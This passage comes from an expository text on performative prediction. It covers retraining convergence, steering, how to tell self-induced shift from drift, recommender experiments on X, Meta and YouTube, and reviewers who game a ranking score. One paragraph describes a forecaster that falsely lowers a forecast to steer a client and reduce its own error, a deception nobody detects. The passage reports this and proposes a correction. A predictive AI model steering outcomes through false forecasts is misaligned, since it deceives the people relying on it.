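The other two numbers describe the loss $\ell$. Training follows the slope of the loss, called the gradient, down to the point where the average slope is zero. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient can change as the data or the settings change. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the loss's minimum curvature. A loss with a large $\gamma$ is like a steep-sided bowl, so a small change in the gradient barely moves its lowest point.

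Perdomo and colleagues proved that if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, and that the distance to it shrinks by a fixed factor or better each time:

$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_{PS}\rVert \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{t}\lVert\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\rVert.$$

The proof takes two models whose settings are a distance $d$ apart and compares the best fits to the data each one produces. The two sets of data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$. The average gradient on the first set is zero at its best fit, so by smoothness the average gradient on the second set is at most $\beta\varepsilon d$ at that same point. Strong convexity then implies that this point is within $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$ of the best fit to the second set. Retraining therefore leaves the two models at most $(\varepsilon\beta/\gamma)d$ apart. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$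 is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem shows that repeated retraining converges on the same model from any starting point.

The same paper gives a counterexample for each assumption. Without strong convexity, retraining can flip forever between two extreme models, however weakly the data respond. It can do the same if the loss has a kink, which makes it non-smooth. If $\varepsilon$ is at or above $\gamma/\beta$, the models can move further away with every round. And if the data change abruptly when the model crosses some threshold, as in the Covid example, there may be no stable model.

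These are worst cases, and retraining often does better. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants adjust three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. They started from real credit records for 18,357 people but invented the rule for how applicants respond. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the response was weak and failed to settle when it was strong. A variant that takes one small training step per deployment also settled when the response was weak, although none of the $\varepsilon$ values they tried was low enough for the theory to guarantee it.

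### A forecast that raises the default rate

A hypothetical bank makes a single forecast $\theta$ of the default rate at its many branches. When the forecast goes up, the bank charges more interest, which pushes more borrowers into default. The average default rate is $\mu_0 + \varepsilon\theta$, where $\mu_0 = 6\%$ is the rate when the forecast has no effect. The bank measures its forecast by squared error, so the best fit to any set of data is the average. For this loss $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the theorem guarantees convergence when $\varepsilon$ is below 1.

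The bank's first forecast is 6%, based on records from before it began forecasting. Each later forecast is the average default rate that followed the previous forecast.

| Times retrained | Forecast if $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Forecast if $\varepsilon = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 21.8% |
| 3 | 11.3% | 32.2% |
| 4 | 11.6% | 44.6% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 59.6% |
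| 6 | 11.9% | 77.5% |
| 7 | 12.0% | 99.0% |

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the gap to the stable point halves each time, and the forecast settles at $6\%/(1-0.5) = 12\%$. This forecast is exactly right on average, but it is double the default rate the bank started with, and the bank's own forecasting caused the increase.

With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, each correction causes a larger error than the one it fixes. The equation's solution is an impossible default rate of −30%, and retraining moves away from it. In a real market the response would have to level off before everyone defaulted, so a straight line can describe only the early part of the rise.

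### Learning and steering

The bank's squared error comes from the gap between its forecast and the average default rate, and from the variation between branches, which a single forecast cannot capture. If that variation never changes, 12% is optimal as well as stable, because it reduces the gap to zero.

Now let the branches become more alike as the forecast rises, with a variance of $40 - 2\theta$ for forecasts below 20%, measured in squared percentage points. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the performative risk is

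$$\text{PR}(\theta) = (6 - 0.5\theta)^2 + (40 - 2\theta).$$

Retraining still leads to 12%, because the best fit is still the average. But performative risk is lowest at 16%. When the bank forecasts 16%, the actual average is 14%, so the forecast is 2 points too high, but the branches vary so much less that the total error is lower.

| | Forecast of 12% | Forecast of 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Error on data collected while the bank forecast 12% | 16 | 32 |
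| Error on the data that the forecast itself produces | 16 | 12 |

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk in a way that explains the table. If $\phi$ is the model now in use and $\theta$ is a possible replacement, then

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big].$$

The first term is the replacement's error on current data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The term in brackets is the change in error caused by the change in the data, and steering means making this term negative. For a switch from 12% to 16%, the sum is $32 - 20 = 12$. The switch would lower the bank's error even though 16% is further from the truth about its current borrowers. It would also lead 2 more borrowers in every 100 to default, which "optimal" doesn't take into account because it refers only to the bank's error.

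No analysis of the data collected at 12% could show that 16% is better. On those data, 16% has twice the error. A second bank, whose branches always have a variance of 16, would collect the same data at 12%, but switching to 16% would raise its error from 16 to 20. The two banks differ only in how they would respond to a forecast that neither has tried. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data that a stable model produces never give its developer grounds to doubt it.

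The stronger the response, the more a developer can lose by settling for a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that when the loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex and changes at a rate of at most $L_z$ as the data change, stable and optimal models are at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the response. A developer therefore gains little from steering when the response is weak. Finding the optimum is also much harder than finding a stable point, because it requires knowing $D(\theta)$ for models nobody has deployed.

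Falling variation arises naturally with yes-or-no outcomes. An event with a 90% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance, so a forecaster with some influence can gain by pushing outcomes towards certainty. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who advises a client choosing between two actions. The first succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time, and the client picks whichever has the higher forecast chance of success. An honest forecaster sends the client to the first action and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely gives the first action a 20% chance sends the client to the second, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. The client never takes the first action, so nobody finds out that the forecast for it was false.

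They propose estimating the unavoidable variation and subtracting it from the forecaster's error. At the invented bank, this would leave an error of 0 at 12% and 4 at 16%, so there would be no gain from steering. Ordinary retraining ends at 12% even without this correction, and only a learner that accounts for how its outputs affect later data would move on to 16%.

### Telling self-induced shift from ordinary drift

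If defaults rise among people with the same credit score, a bank cannot tell from its own records whether its model or the wider economy is responsible. More records of the same kind would not help. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that data from a single deployed model lack coverage because everyone with the same features received the same prediction, which leaves no similar people with different predictions to compare. The developer has to find or create data that allow this comparison.

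The most direct way to separate a model's effect from ordinary drift is a randomised holdout, in which the developer leaves a random group of cases to the old procedure. For example, a bank's default rate might be 8% before it introduces a model and, a year later, 10% in the holdout and 13% among everyone else. Of the 5-point increase outside the holdout, ordinary drift then accounts for 2 points and the model for 3.

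Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, call this 3-point difference the deployment effect. They define the retraining effect as the difference between outcomes under a new version and under the version it replaces. They show that neither effect can be estimated from data on only one of the two conditions without further assumptions. A developer who cannot randomise needs to measure, in both conditions, variables that account for how the prediction affects the outcome, such as the treatment each patient received. In medicine, randomising may be unethical because it would withhold a useful alarm from some patients.

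A holdout works only if the treatment of one group does not affect the other. Drivers without a navigation app sit in the same jam as drivers who follow one, so comparing them could show no effect even if the app caused the jam. Randomising larger units that have little contact with each other, such as whole towns, solves this problem but leaves fewer units to compare, which makes the estimate less precise.

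A staged rollout helps distinguish shifts caused by the model from shifts with other causes. The developer introduces the model in a few towns, then in a few more, ideally in random order. A recession reaches all the towns at about the same time, whereas a shift caused by the model should begin in each town after the model arrives there. The method can miss a slow response if the last towns get the model before people in the first have adapted. It can also mislead if people in the waiting towns hear about the model and prepare for it.

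Outsiders can sometimes run an experiment without the developer's help. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a study that used a browser extension to rearrange search results at random for the people who installed it. Consistently moving the top result down cut its traffic by as much as 66%. The study measured how a result's position affects clicks, which is one step in the feedback from a search engine to its data, but not how the engine's later models would change.

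A fixed cutoff for acting on a model's predictions can take the place of randomisation. Schools that help pupils who seem unlikely to graduate often use such a cutoff to decide who gets help. Pupils just above and just below it are nearly the same, so a jump in graduation rates between them is probably due to the help. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites evidence of such a jump in Wisconsin's public schools. The comparison shows the effect only for pupils near the cutoff.

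Another approach is to forecast the outcome of each possible action. In the Covid example, a forecaster could predict many cases without social distancing and few cases with it. Both predictions can be correct whatever officials decide. Boeken and colleagues (2025) show that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, because the link from action to outcome then does not depend on the forecast.

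A developer can locate a shift by recording each person's features, the prediction, the action and the outcome, then checking separately whether the actions have changed and whether outcomes have changed for people with the same features and the same action. A change in those outcomes suggests ordinary drift, provided that the model affects outcomes only through the actions. That condition fails if, for example, borrowers also rearrange their finances to suit the model.

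### Lucas, Goodhart and strategic classification

The Lucas critique can apply without any predictive model, as when lenders stopped interviewing applicants because they could sell the loans. Performative prediction covers only changes caused by deploying a model, but no one has to be responding to an incentive. For example, a hospital's follow-up can prevent a predicted readmission even if the patient did nothing to affect the score.

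Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less useful once people treat it as a target. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books after learning that the number of books at home helps predict a child's success at school. This is performative prediction if a deployed model prompted the purchase. Performative prediction also covers cases outside Goodhart's law, such as drivers who crowd onto a recommended road without trying to manipulate any measure.

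Strategic classification models deliberate adaptation. Each person starts with features $x$ and changes them to the $x'$ that maximises $u(x',\theta) - c(x',x)$, where $u$ is the benefit of the model's decision and $c$ is the cost of the change. In the standard version, these changes don't affect the true outcome, so an applicant who closes a credit line gets a better score but is no more likely to repay. Perdomo and colleagues show that this is a special case of performative prediction, because the rule for how people respond determines $D(\theta)$.

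A rule for how people respond to a model lets a developer predict their response before deploying it, if the rule is correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report two problems with the usual assumption that everyone is perfectly rational and fully informed. It implies sudden jumps in behaviour that often do not occur. Its conclusions are also fragile, because retraining converges if everyone behaves strategically, but stable points can disappear if even a small share of people do not.

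### Limits of the theory and recent progress

The original theory assumes that the distribution map has no memory, so that a given model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. Real people take time to adapt. One extension that Kehrenberg and colleagues describe lets only part of the population respond in each round:

$$Q_t = \lambda Q_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)D(\theta_t),$$

where $Q_t$ is the distribution in round $t$ and $\lambda$ is the share that stays as it was. If $\lambda = 0.8$ at the invented bank, the stable forecast for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is still 12%, but the bank needs 24 rounds to get within half a point of it, compared with 4 rounds when everyone responds at once. For $\varepsilon = 1.2$ the forecasts run 6.0%, 7.4%, 8.9%, 10.5%. The bank would see defaults rise by about 1.5 points a round, which looks just like a steady worsening of the economy, although the process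 is the start of a runaway spiral.

The assumption that data respond smoothly to changes in the model is a more serious limit. Organisations often act when a score crosses a threshold, so a small change to the model can make the data jump. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the early restrictions "patently false in practice". Even with a smooth response, it may be impossible to find a single stable model in reasonable time once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is clearly above 1. Recent work has shown that the problem is then PPAD-hard, like finding equilibria in games, and no fast general method is known for such problems.

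*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* avoids both obstacles by letting the developer choose at random among several models. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average error on the data the mixture produced. In the Covid example, a forecaster could choose at random between forecasts of 50% and 51%. The first leads to an outbreak and the second prevents one, so outbreaks happen half the time, and no fixed forecast would do much better on that record. A stable mixture can still be inaccurate, since this forecaster does no better than someone guessing a coin toss.

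The proof relies on no-regret algorithms, which adjust a model after each observation so that its average error over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Some common forms of gradient descent have this property. The same standard defines a stable mixture, so a developer who picks at random among the models that such an algorithm has deployed gets a nearly stable mixture. This holds however people respond, and the paper extends the result to responses that depend on the whole history of deployed models.

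The drawback is that this can take many deployments. For a general convex loss, the distance from stability shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ deployments, so reaching 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000. Farina and Perdomo's second method needs roughly $d\log(1/\delta)$ deployments to get within $\delta$ of stability, where $d$ is the number of settings in the model. Ignoring constants, that is a few dozen deployments for ten settings and $\delta = 0.01$. They suggest a large social media platform might manage about that many in a year. The method is impractical with billions of settings, and they prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. They also show that when $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is at most 1, the average of the models in their mixture is itself a stable model, so the developer does not need to randomise under the original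 conditions.

Other recent results still depend on the old conditions. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), which concerns forecasts given as ranges, assumes smoothness, strong convexity and $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma < 1$ for models with continuous settings. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) studies several developers who retrain at once, with an error of at most $\eta$ in each round. If each round would otherwise shrink the distance to equilibrium by a factor $\alpha$, the models end up within $\eta/(1-\alpha)$ of it. This bound is $2\eta$ when $\alpha = 0.5$ and $20\eta$ when $\alpha = 0.95$. Retraining close to the threshold can therefore be stable in theory and still leave the models far from equilibrium.

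Most of the 2026 methods for finding stable mixtures still need a convex loss, which has a single valley for training to descend. A large neural network's loss is not convex in its settings. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point to one way around this, which is to measure sensitivity to changes in a model's predictions instead of its settings. Retraining can then converge even when the loss is not convex in the settings. This measure is also more realistic, since people respond to what a model predicts for them and rarely know its settings.

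Developers cannot learn from these results how large $\varepsilon$ is. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a range of models, and most experiments in the field add a simulated response to a fixed set of real records.

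## Recommender systems and the preferences of their users

Recommender systems are one of the few kinds of deployed models where researchers have measured how real people respond. Some platforms let users turn off recommendations, so researchers can pay a randomly chosen half of a group to do so and compare them with the other half.

A recommender can change the data it learns from by changing who stays on the platform, what users see and click, or what they want. In an invented example, a platform has 600 users. Half are keen on politics and click 30% of the political posts they see, while the other half click 10%. Everyone sees 20 political posts a week, so users click 20% of them overall. Some months after the platform installs a new recommender, users click 25%. The table gives three possible reasons, listing figures for keen users first and other users second.

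| | Number of users | Political posts each user sees | Share of those posts they click | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 300 and 300 | 20 and 20 | 30% and 10% | 20% |
| Uninterested users leave | 300 and 100 | 20 and 20 | 30% and 10% | 25% |
| Keen users see more politics, others less | 300 and 300 | 30 and 10 | 30% and 10% | 25% |
| Everyone comes to like politics more | 300 and 300 | 20 and 20 | 35% and 15% | 25% |

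Users leaving or seeing different posts is covariate shift, because each kind of user still reacts to a political post as before. A change in what users want is concept shift.

This classification assumes that the model can distinguish keen users from the rest. If it can't, all three cases look like concept shift, because the click rate on a political post rises from 20% to 25%. Mortgage default models had this problem when the pool gained more high-risk borrowers with the same credit scores as sound ones.

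The platform's logs would settle the invented example, since they record who left and what each person saw. Real logs are harder to interpret because a recommender picks posts it predicts a person will click. If a woman clicks a larger share of political posts this month, she may have come to like politics more, or the system may have learned which political posts she already liked. An election may also have raised everyone's interest. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) describes what people watch as an unobserved combination of their preferences and the platform's design, which influence each other.

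Accuracy isn't a reliable warning sign either, because a recommender can go on predicting well while its users change. Many recommenders take a person's recent behaviour as an input. When her tastes change, her clicks change too, and the model soon treats her as a different kind of user, whereas a mortgage lender had to wait two years for the equivalent information. The change would be concept shift for a model given only her age and country, but here it is partly covariate shift because the model's inputs change too.

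### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used the choice between two feeds that the social network X gave its users in 2023. An algorithm selected and ordered the posts in one feed, including some from accounts the user did not follow, while the other showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. The researchers worked without X's cooperation. The polling company YouGov recruited active American users for them in July 2023, 76% of whom were on the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

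The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which one the person had used before, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the second. About 85% of them said they had stayed on their assigned feed always or most of the time.

The design contains two experiments. The first covers the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, and compares those who moved to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed to measure the effect of switching the algorithm on. The second makes the reverse comparison among the other 3,759 people, who began on the algorithmic feed, to measure the effect of switching it off. The differences below are in percentage points.

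| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
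| Follows a political activist's account | +2.3 | −0.7 |

Every effect of switching on is statistically significant at the 5% level except the one for activists' accounts, which narrowly misses it. No effect of switching off is significant. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much warmer they felt towards their own party than towards the other.

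The estimated effects of switching the algorithm on are imprecise for individual questions. For views of the Trump investigations, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. An index that combines all the questions on policy and current events is more reliable. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

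The experiment was probably large enough to detect an effect of switching off. The index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, again in a conservative direction, and the published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.04 either way, which rules out a reversal of 0.12.

The two feeds had quite different content. Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts under each setting. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological feed, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. Political activists' share was 27.3% in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% in the chronological feed, while news organisations' share was 11.3% and 26.7%.

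Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. Someone who switches the algorithm on discovers new accounts, follows some of them, and still sees their posts after switching it off. In the survey after seven weeks, the researchers checked what participants would see on the chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people the experiment had moved to the algorithm than for people who had never moved. There was no such gap before the experiment.

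The list of accounts a user follows fully determines the chronological feed, and earlier research that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that it largely shapes algorithmic feeds too. So when the algorithm leads a user to follow an account, it changes an input to its own later recommendations, and the change lasts until the user unfollows the account. This is self-induced shift in a single user's data, and it can occur without retraining the model.

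The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence on attitudes. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed. About 32 of the 270 who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account, compared with 23 of the 286 who stayed on the chronological feed.

A new follow also does not prove a new preference. A person may follow an account because the algorithm showed it to her, even though she would have liked it earlier too. The survey answers are better evidence that something about the users themselves changed. But an opinion about Zelensky is different from a taste for posts about him, and the experiment did not test whether people became more likely to click on the same post, which would be direct evidence of concept shift.

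In the experiment, switching the algorithm on also made people less likely to cut down their use of X. People who use a platform more contribute more of its data, so a recommender that keeps some people more active than others can change the average click in the logs without changing anyone's preferences.

The comparison between switching the algorithm on and switching it off has a weakness, because no user in the study did both. Users who began on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default and were, on average, slightly older and more educated. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such traits, and the asymmetry remained. They accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still explain part of it, since it might affect both which feed a person chooses and how the person reacts to new content.

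### Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

The best-known earlier experiment only switched the algorithm off. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American election. They recruited people through invitations at the top of their feeds and randomly assigned them to keep the algorithmic feed or move to a chronological one, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

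Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that moving people to a chronological feed increased posts from untrustworthy sources, normally 2.6% of a Facebook feed, by 68.8% and reduced uncivil posts by 43%. People also used the platforms less. But over three months their political knowledge, polarisation on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

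Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had leaked internal company documents, raised an objection at the time that anticipated the result from X (Stars and Stripes, 2023). She argued that by the autumn of 2020 thousands of users had already joined very large groups, which would keep filling their feeds after the switch. She also noted that Meta already had strong election measures in place. After the vote, while the experiment was still running, Meta made further temporary changes to limit false claims of voter fraud. Because of these measures, the algorithm in the comparison was not Facebook's usual one.

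Researchers have tried to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from that of viewers' own choices. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants. In the first three experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. Some participants were shown two recommendations that took the same side as the last video and two that took the other side, while the rest were shown three on the same side and one on the other. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

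The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals who received them chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose liberal videos 12 points less often. Someone choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points because the mix of videos on offer had changed. The change in supply could therefore explain the whole change in viewing, without any change in people's tastes.

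The slanted recommendations hardly changed attitudes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the only significant effects were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in one of the two experiments on the minimum wage. A fourth experiment showed people a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage instead of letting them choose. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than sequences that did not.

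The side taken by the first video had a small effect on the opinions of moderate participants who then received slanted recommendations. However, the experiments did not personalise recommendations, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months or years of use, or on a small group of susceptible people.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots in place of people. They picked 125 viewing histories, most of them heavy in far-right videos, from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans, collected between October 2021 and December 2022. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos on YouTube, so that the recommender had the same information about all four bots. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations, for example by always playing the top suggestion in the sidebar.

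The gap between the real person's later viewing and a bot's is an estimate of how much the person's own choices added. If $y$ is the average partisan slant of the videos, it is

$$\hat y_{\text{preference}} = y_{\text{person}} - y_{\text{recommendations}}.$$

Under all three rules, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than the real people, so the recommender had a moderating effect on average. The gap was largest for the most partisan histories. An extra test in which the bots also subscribed to the person's three most-watched channels gave very similar results.

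A second experiment measured how long the recommender's suggestions continued to reflect old behaviour. Bots with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. Far-right videos disappeared from their sidebars after 30 to 40 moderate videos but still appeared occasionally on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history made the homepage slower to change but did not affect the sidebar.

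The method measures exposure well, but it can't detect a change in preferences, because a bot has none. It also takes the person's history as given, although the people in the panel had been using YouTube with recommendations switched on, perhaps for years. If earlier recommendations had given someone a taste for partisan videos, the formula would count that taste as the person's own. The results apply only to YouTube as it was after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content.

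### How far the asymmetry explains the other results

The asymmetry on X fits the Meta result well. Meta's users had already built up their friends, pages and groups under the algorithmic feed before the experiment. Switching the algorithm off had no measurable political effect on either company's platforms. Gauthier and colleagues also point to a study in which people who stopped using Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. Their explanation predicts this, because people who leave the platform stop seeing the accounts they follow, while people who only change the feed setting still see them.

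But the Meta result might not need this explanation, because Meta might have found no effect even if it had also tested switching the algorithm on and measured the same outcomes. Switching the algorithm on did not change affective polarisation on X. It did shift people in a conservative direction, but people who all shift the same way need not end up further apart on issues. Malhotra, one of the Meta researchers, suggested that adding content could have a stronger effect than removing it, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, but nobody has tested this on Facebook.

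A feed can change affective polarisation, at least when it is designed to. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down within X's algorithmic feed, which changed how people felt about the other party. X's own algorithm may not have changed that kind of content enough to have this effect.

The asymmetry does not explain the results of the YouTube-style experiments. Participants came to the artificial site with no history on it, so assigning them to slanted recommendations was more like switching an algorithm on. The difference is most likely due to time. People on X had seven weeks to find new accounts and see their posts every day, while participants on the artificial site had 23 minutes and nothing to follow. Liu and colleagues reply that persuasion experiments often find effects after much shorter exposure,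 with a median of 101 seconds in the studies they reviewed. That is a fair point about single messages, but a recommender changes only the mix of messages, and its effect may build up more slowly.

The results may also differ less than they appear to. The smallest effects that the experiments by Liu and colleagues could reliably detect were 0.02 to 0.04 on their scale. Assuming answers on that scale had a standard deviation of 0.25, the effect of 0.12 standard deviations found on X would equal 0.03. The YouTube-style experiments could barely have detected an effect of that size, even if it had appeared in full after 23 minutes.

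The bot study uses a different baseline. On X, the algorithm's feed was compared with a list of posts from accounts the user had chosen to follow. On YouTube, the recommendations were compared with what a heavy partisan viewer would have watched anyway. A recommender can make a feed more conservative than the posts from followed accounts and still less partisan than what a heavy partisan viewer would choose. The companies' aims may also differ. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts in 2023 under an owner with strong political views, though Gauthier and colleagues note that a study of Twitter's algorithm from before he bought the company also found that it favoured right-wing content.

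Together, the experiments give strong evidence that recommenders change what people see and click, but weaker evidence that they change what people want. For political attitudes, the weaker evidence comes largely from the 1,206 people who began on X's chronological feed. Repeating that experiment on another platform would be more useful than another study that switches an algorithm off.

### Simulations of repeated retraining

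None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens when a platform repeatedly retrains its recommender on its users' reactions. Researchers have mostly used simulations to study this, and much of the work concerns diversity. Some studies have found a "diversity paradox", in which each person's choices become more varied while the choices of the whole population become more concentrated. This can happen if a recommender leads everyone to try the same new thing.

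Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated two years of monthly retraining for eight kinds of recommender, starting from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. Each simulated person makes as many choices per day as the real person did. For each choice, the person picks from a list of 20 recommendations with probability $\eta$, and otherwise chooses without the recommender, using a rule that the researchers wrote. At the end of each month, the recommender retrains on the choices made so far.

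The study measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a person consumes all their items equally often and approaches 1 if nearly all their consumption goes to one item. At the end of the two years, people who relied more on recommendations spread their consumption more evenly, slightly on Amazon and clearly on Last.fm. But sales across all Amazon customers generally became more concentrated. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient for the whole population was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. With three of the eight recommenders, the overlap between different customers' purchases more than doubled. The effects on the population were much smaller on Last.fm.

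Over the course of each simulation, however, individual consumption became less diverse, whatever the value of $\eta$. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is an illusion that comes from looking only at the end state, and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

The recommender is probably not the main cause of that narrowing. The values of $\eta$ in the study start at zero, where people ignore recommendations completely, and the decline followed a similar path whatever the value. The rule for independent choices could produce it alone. Under that rule, 40% of the items a person considers come from the person's own past favourites, 40% are popular with everyone, and 20% are unfamiliar items picked at random. The person then favours items with a high value of

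$$V_{u,i} = c_u + G_u \log(1+s_i) + \frac{\lambda}{1+s_i} + \xi_{u,i}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the popularity of item $i$, $G_u$ is the Gini coefficient of user $u$'s past choices, $c_u$ is the user's average number of interactions, $\lambda$ sets a bonus for rare items, and $\xi_{u,i}$ is random noise. Even without a recommender, as a user's consumption becomes more uneven, $G_u$ rises and popular items gain weight, which can make consumption more uneven still.

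The formula also has no lasting term for how much a particular person likes a particular item. Personal taste enters only through the list of past favourites. A recommended product can join that list once the person has bought it, so recommendations affect later independent choices. Because the researchers built this effect into the simulation, the simulation can't provide evidence that real preferences change.

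The concentration of sales on Amazon is the better-supported result, because it did depend on how often people followed recommendations. It also slowed over time, which suggests that retraining was approaching a stable point. But different recommenders had very different effects on the same customers, and the same recommender behaved differently on the two datasets. Barlacchi and colleagues describe field studies as similarly divided, with some finding that recommendations broaden what individuals consume and others, including work on the music service Spotify, finding that they narrow it.

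### The missing step from users to the retrained model

Of the field studies, *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to observing the whole loop. Regular YouTube users installed a browser extension for four weeks, and the analysis covers the 1,188 who were active enough. During the second and third weeks, the extension played news videos in a hidden tab every ten minutes for a random group of 430, to give the recommender a false record of their interests.

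In that group, news rose from 7.9% to 16.4% of recommended videos, and from 4.5% to 18.7% of the videos people watched. In the week after the hidden videos stopped, news still made up 19.0% of recommendations, but it fell to 8.7% of the videos people watched. A banner that encouraged another group to watch news had no significant effect on their viewing. The extra news had no measured effect on political attitudes or beliefs.

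Yu and colleagues also estimated how strongly recommendations and viewing affected each other from one day to the next. A 1% increase in the share of news among recommendations led to a 0.16% increase in its share of viewing the next day, while a 1% increase in its share of viewing led to only a 0.02% increase in its share of recommendations. Over a single day, the recommender influenced users more than they influenced it.

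This is a loop between a recommender and one person's history. The histories of 430 people could hardly affect a model that YouTube trains on the behaviour of more than two billion people. Neither this study nor the experiments on X and Meta's platforms measured how retraining on the altered data changed a model's recommendations.

A longer experiment of the same kind would not fill the gap, because a platform normally retrains its recommender on pooled data from all users and gives everyone the new version. If the treated group's clicks change the model, they change it for the control group too, and comparing the two groups cancels out the effect. To measure the effect, the platform would have to train two copies of the recommender, each on data from only one group, and keep them separate through many rounds of retraining. Only the platform could do this. Even then, both groups would see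 posts and videos by the same creators, who change what they make in response to what the system promotes.

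## Producers who adapt to what the system scores

Newspapers, video makers and advertisers on a platform that ranks content are in a similar position to the lenders who sold their mortgages. They profit when the ranking puts their work in front of people, and the ranking depends on what the platform can measure. If they change their work to suit those measurements, old data no longer describe it. Strategic classification helps explain when these changes ruin a score and when they lead to better work.

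### Padding and real improvement

A hypothetical platform recommends every product review that scores at least 20 points. A review earns 1 point for each product in its comparison table and 2 points for each product the reviewer has tested. The platform chose these weights because both features were common in reliable reviews in the past. Careful reviewers happened to write longer tables, but only testing makes a review more reliable.

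Adding a product to the table costs a reviewer $2, or $2 a point. Testing a product costs $40, or $20 a point. If a recommendation is worth $20, a reviewer can afford 10 points of padding but not a single test. Every review that started with 10 to 19 points therefore rises to exactly 20 through padding alone. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves more generally that when both the score and the costs are linear, people who respond change only the feature that raises their score most cheaply, and they stop at the threshold.

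Suppose 200 reviews started with 20 points or more and 80% of them were reliable, while 300 started with 10 to 19 points and 40% of them were reliable. The last row of the table assumes that extra testing would raise the second group's reliability to 80%.

| | Recommended reviews | Reliable reviews among them | Share reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reviewers respond | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| After they pad their tables | 500 | 280 | 56% |
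| If they test more products instead | 500 | 400 | 80% |

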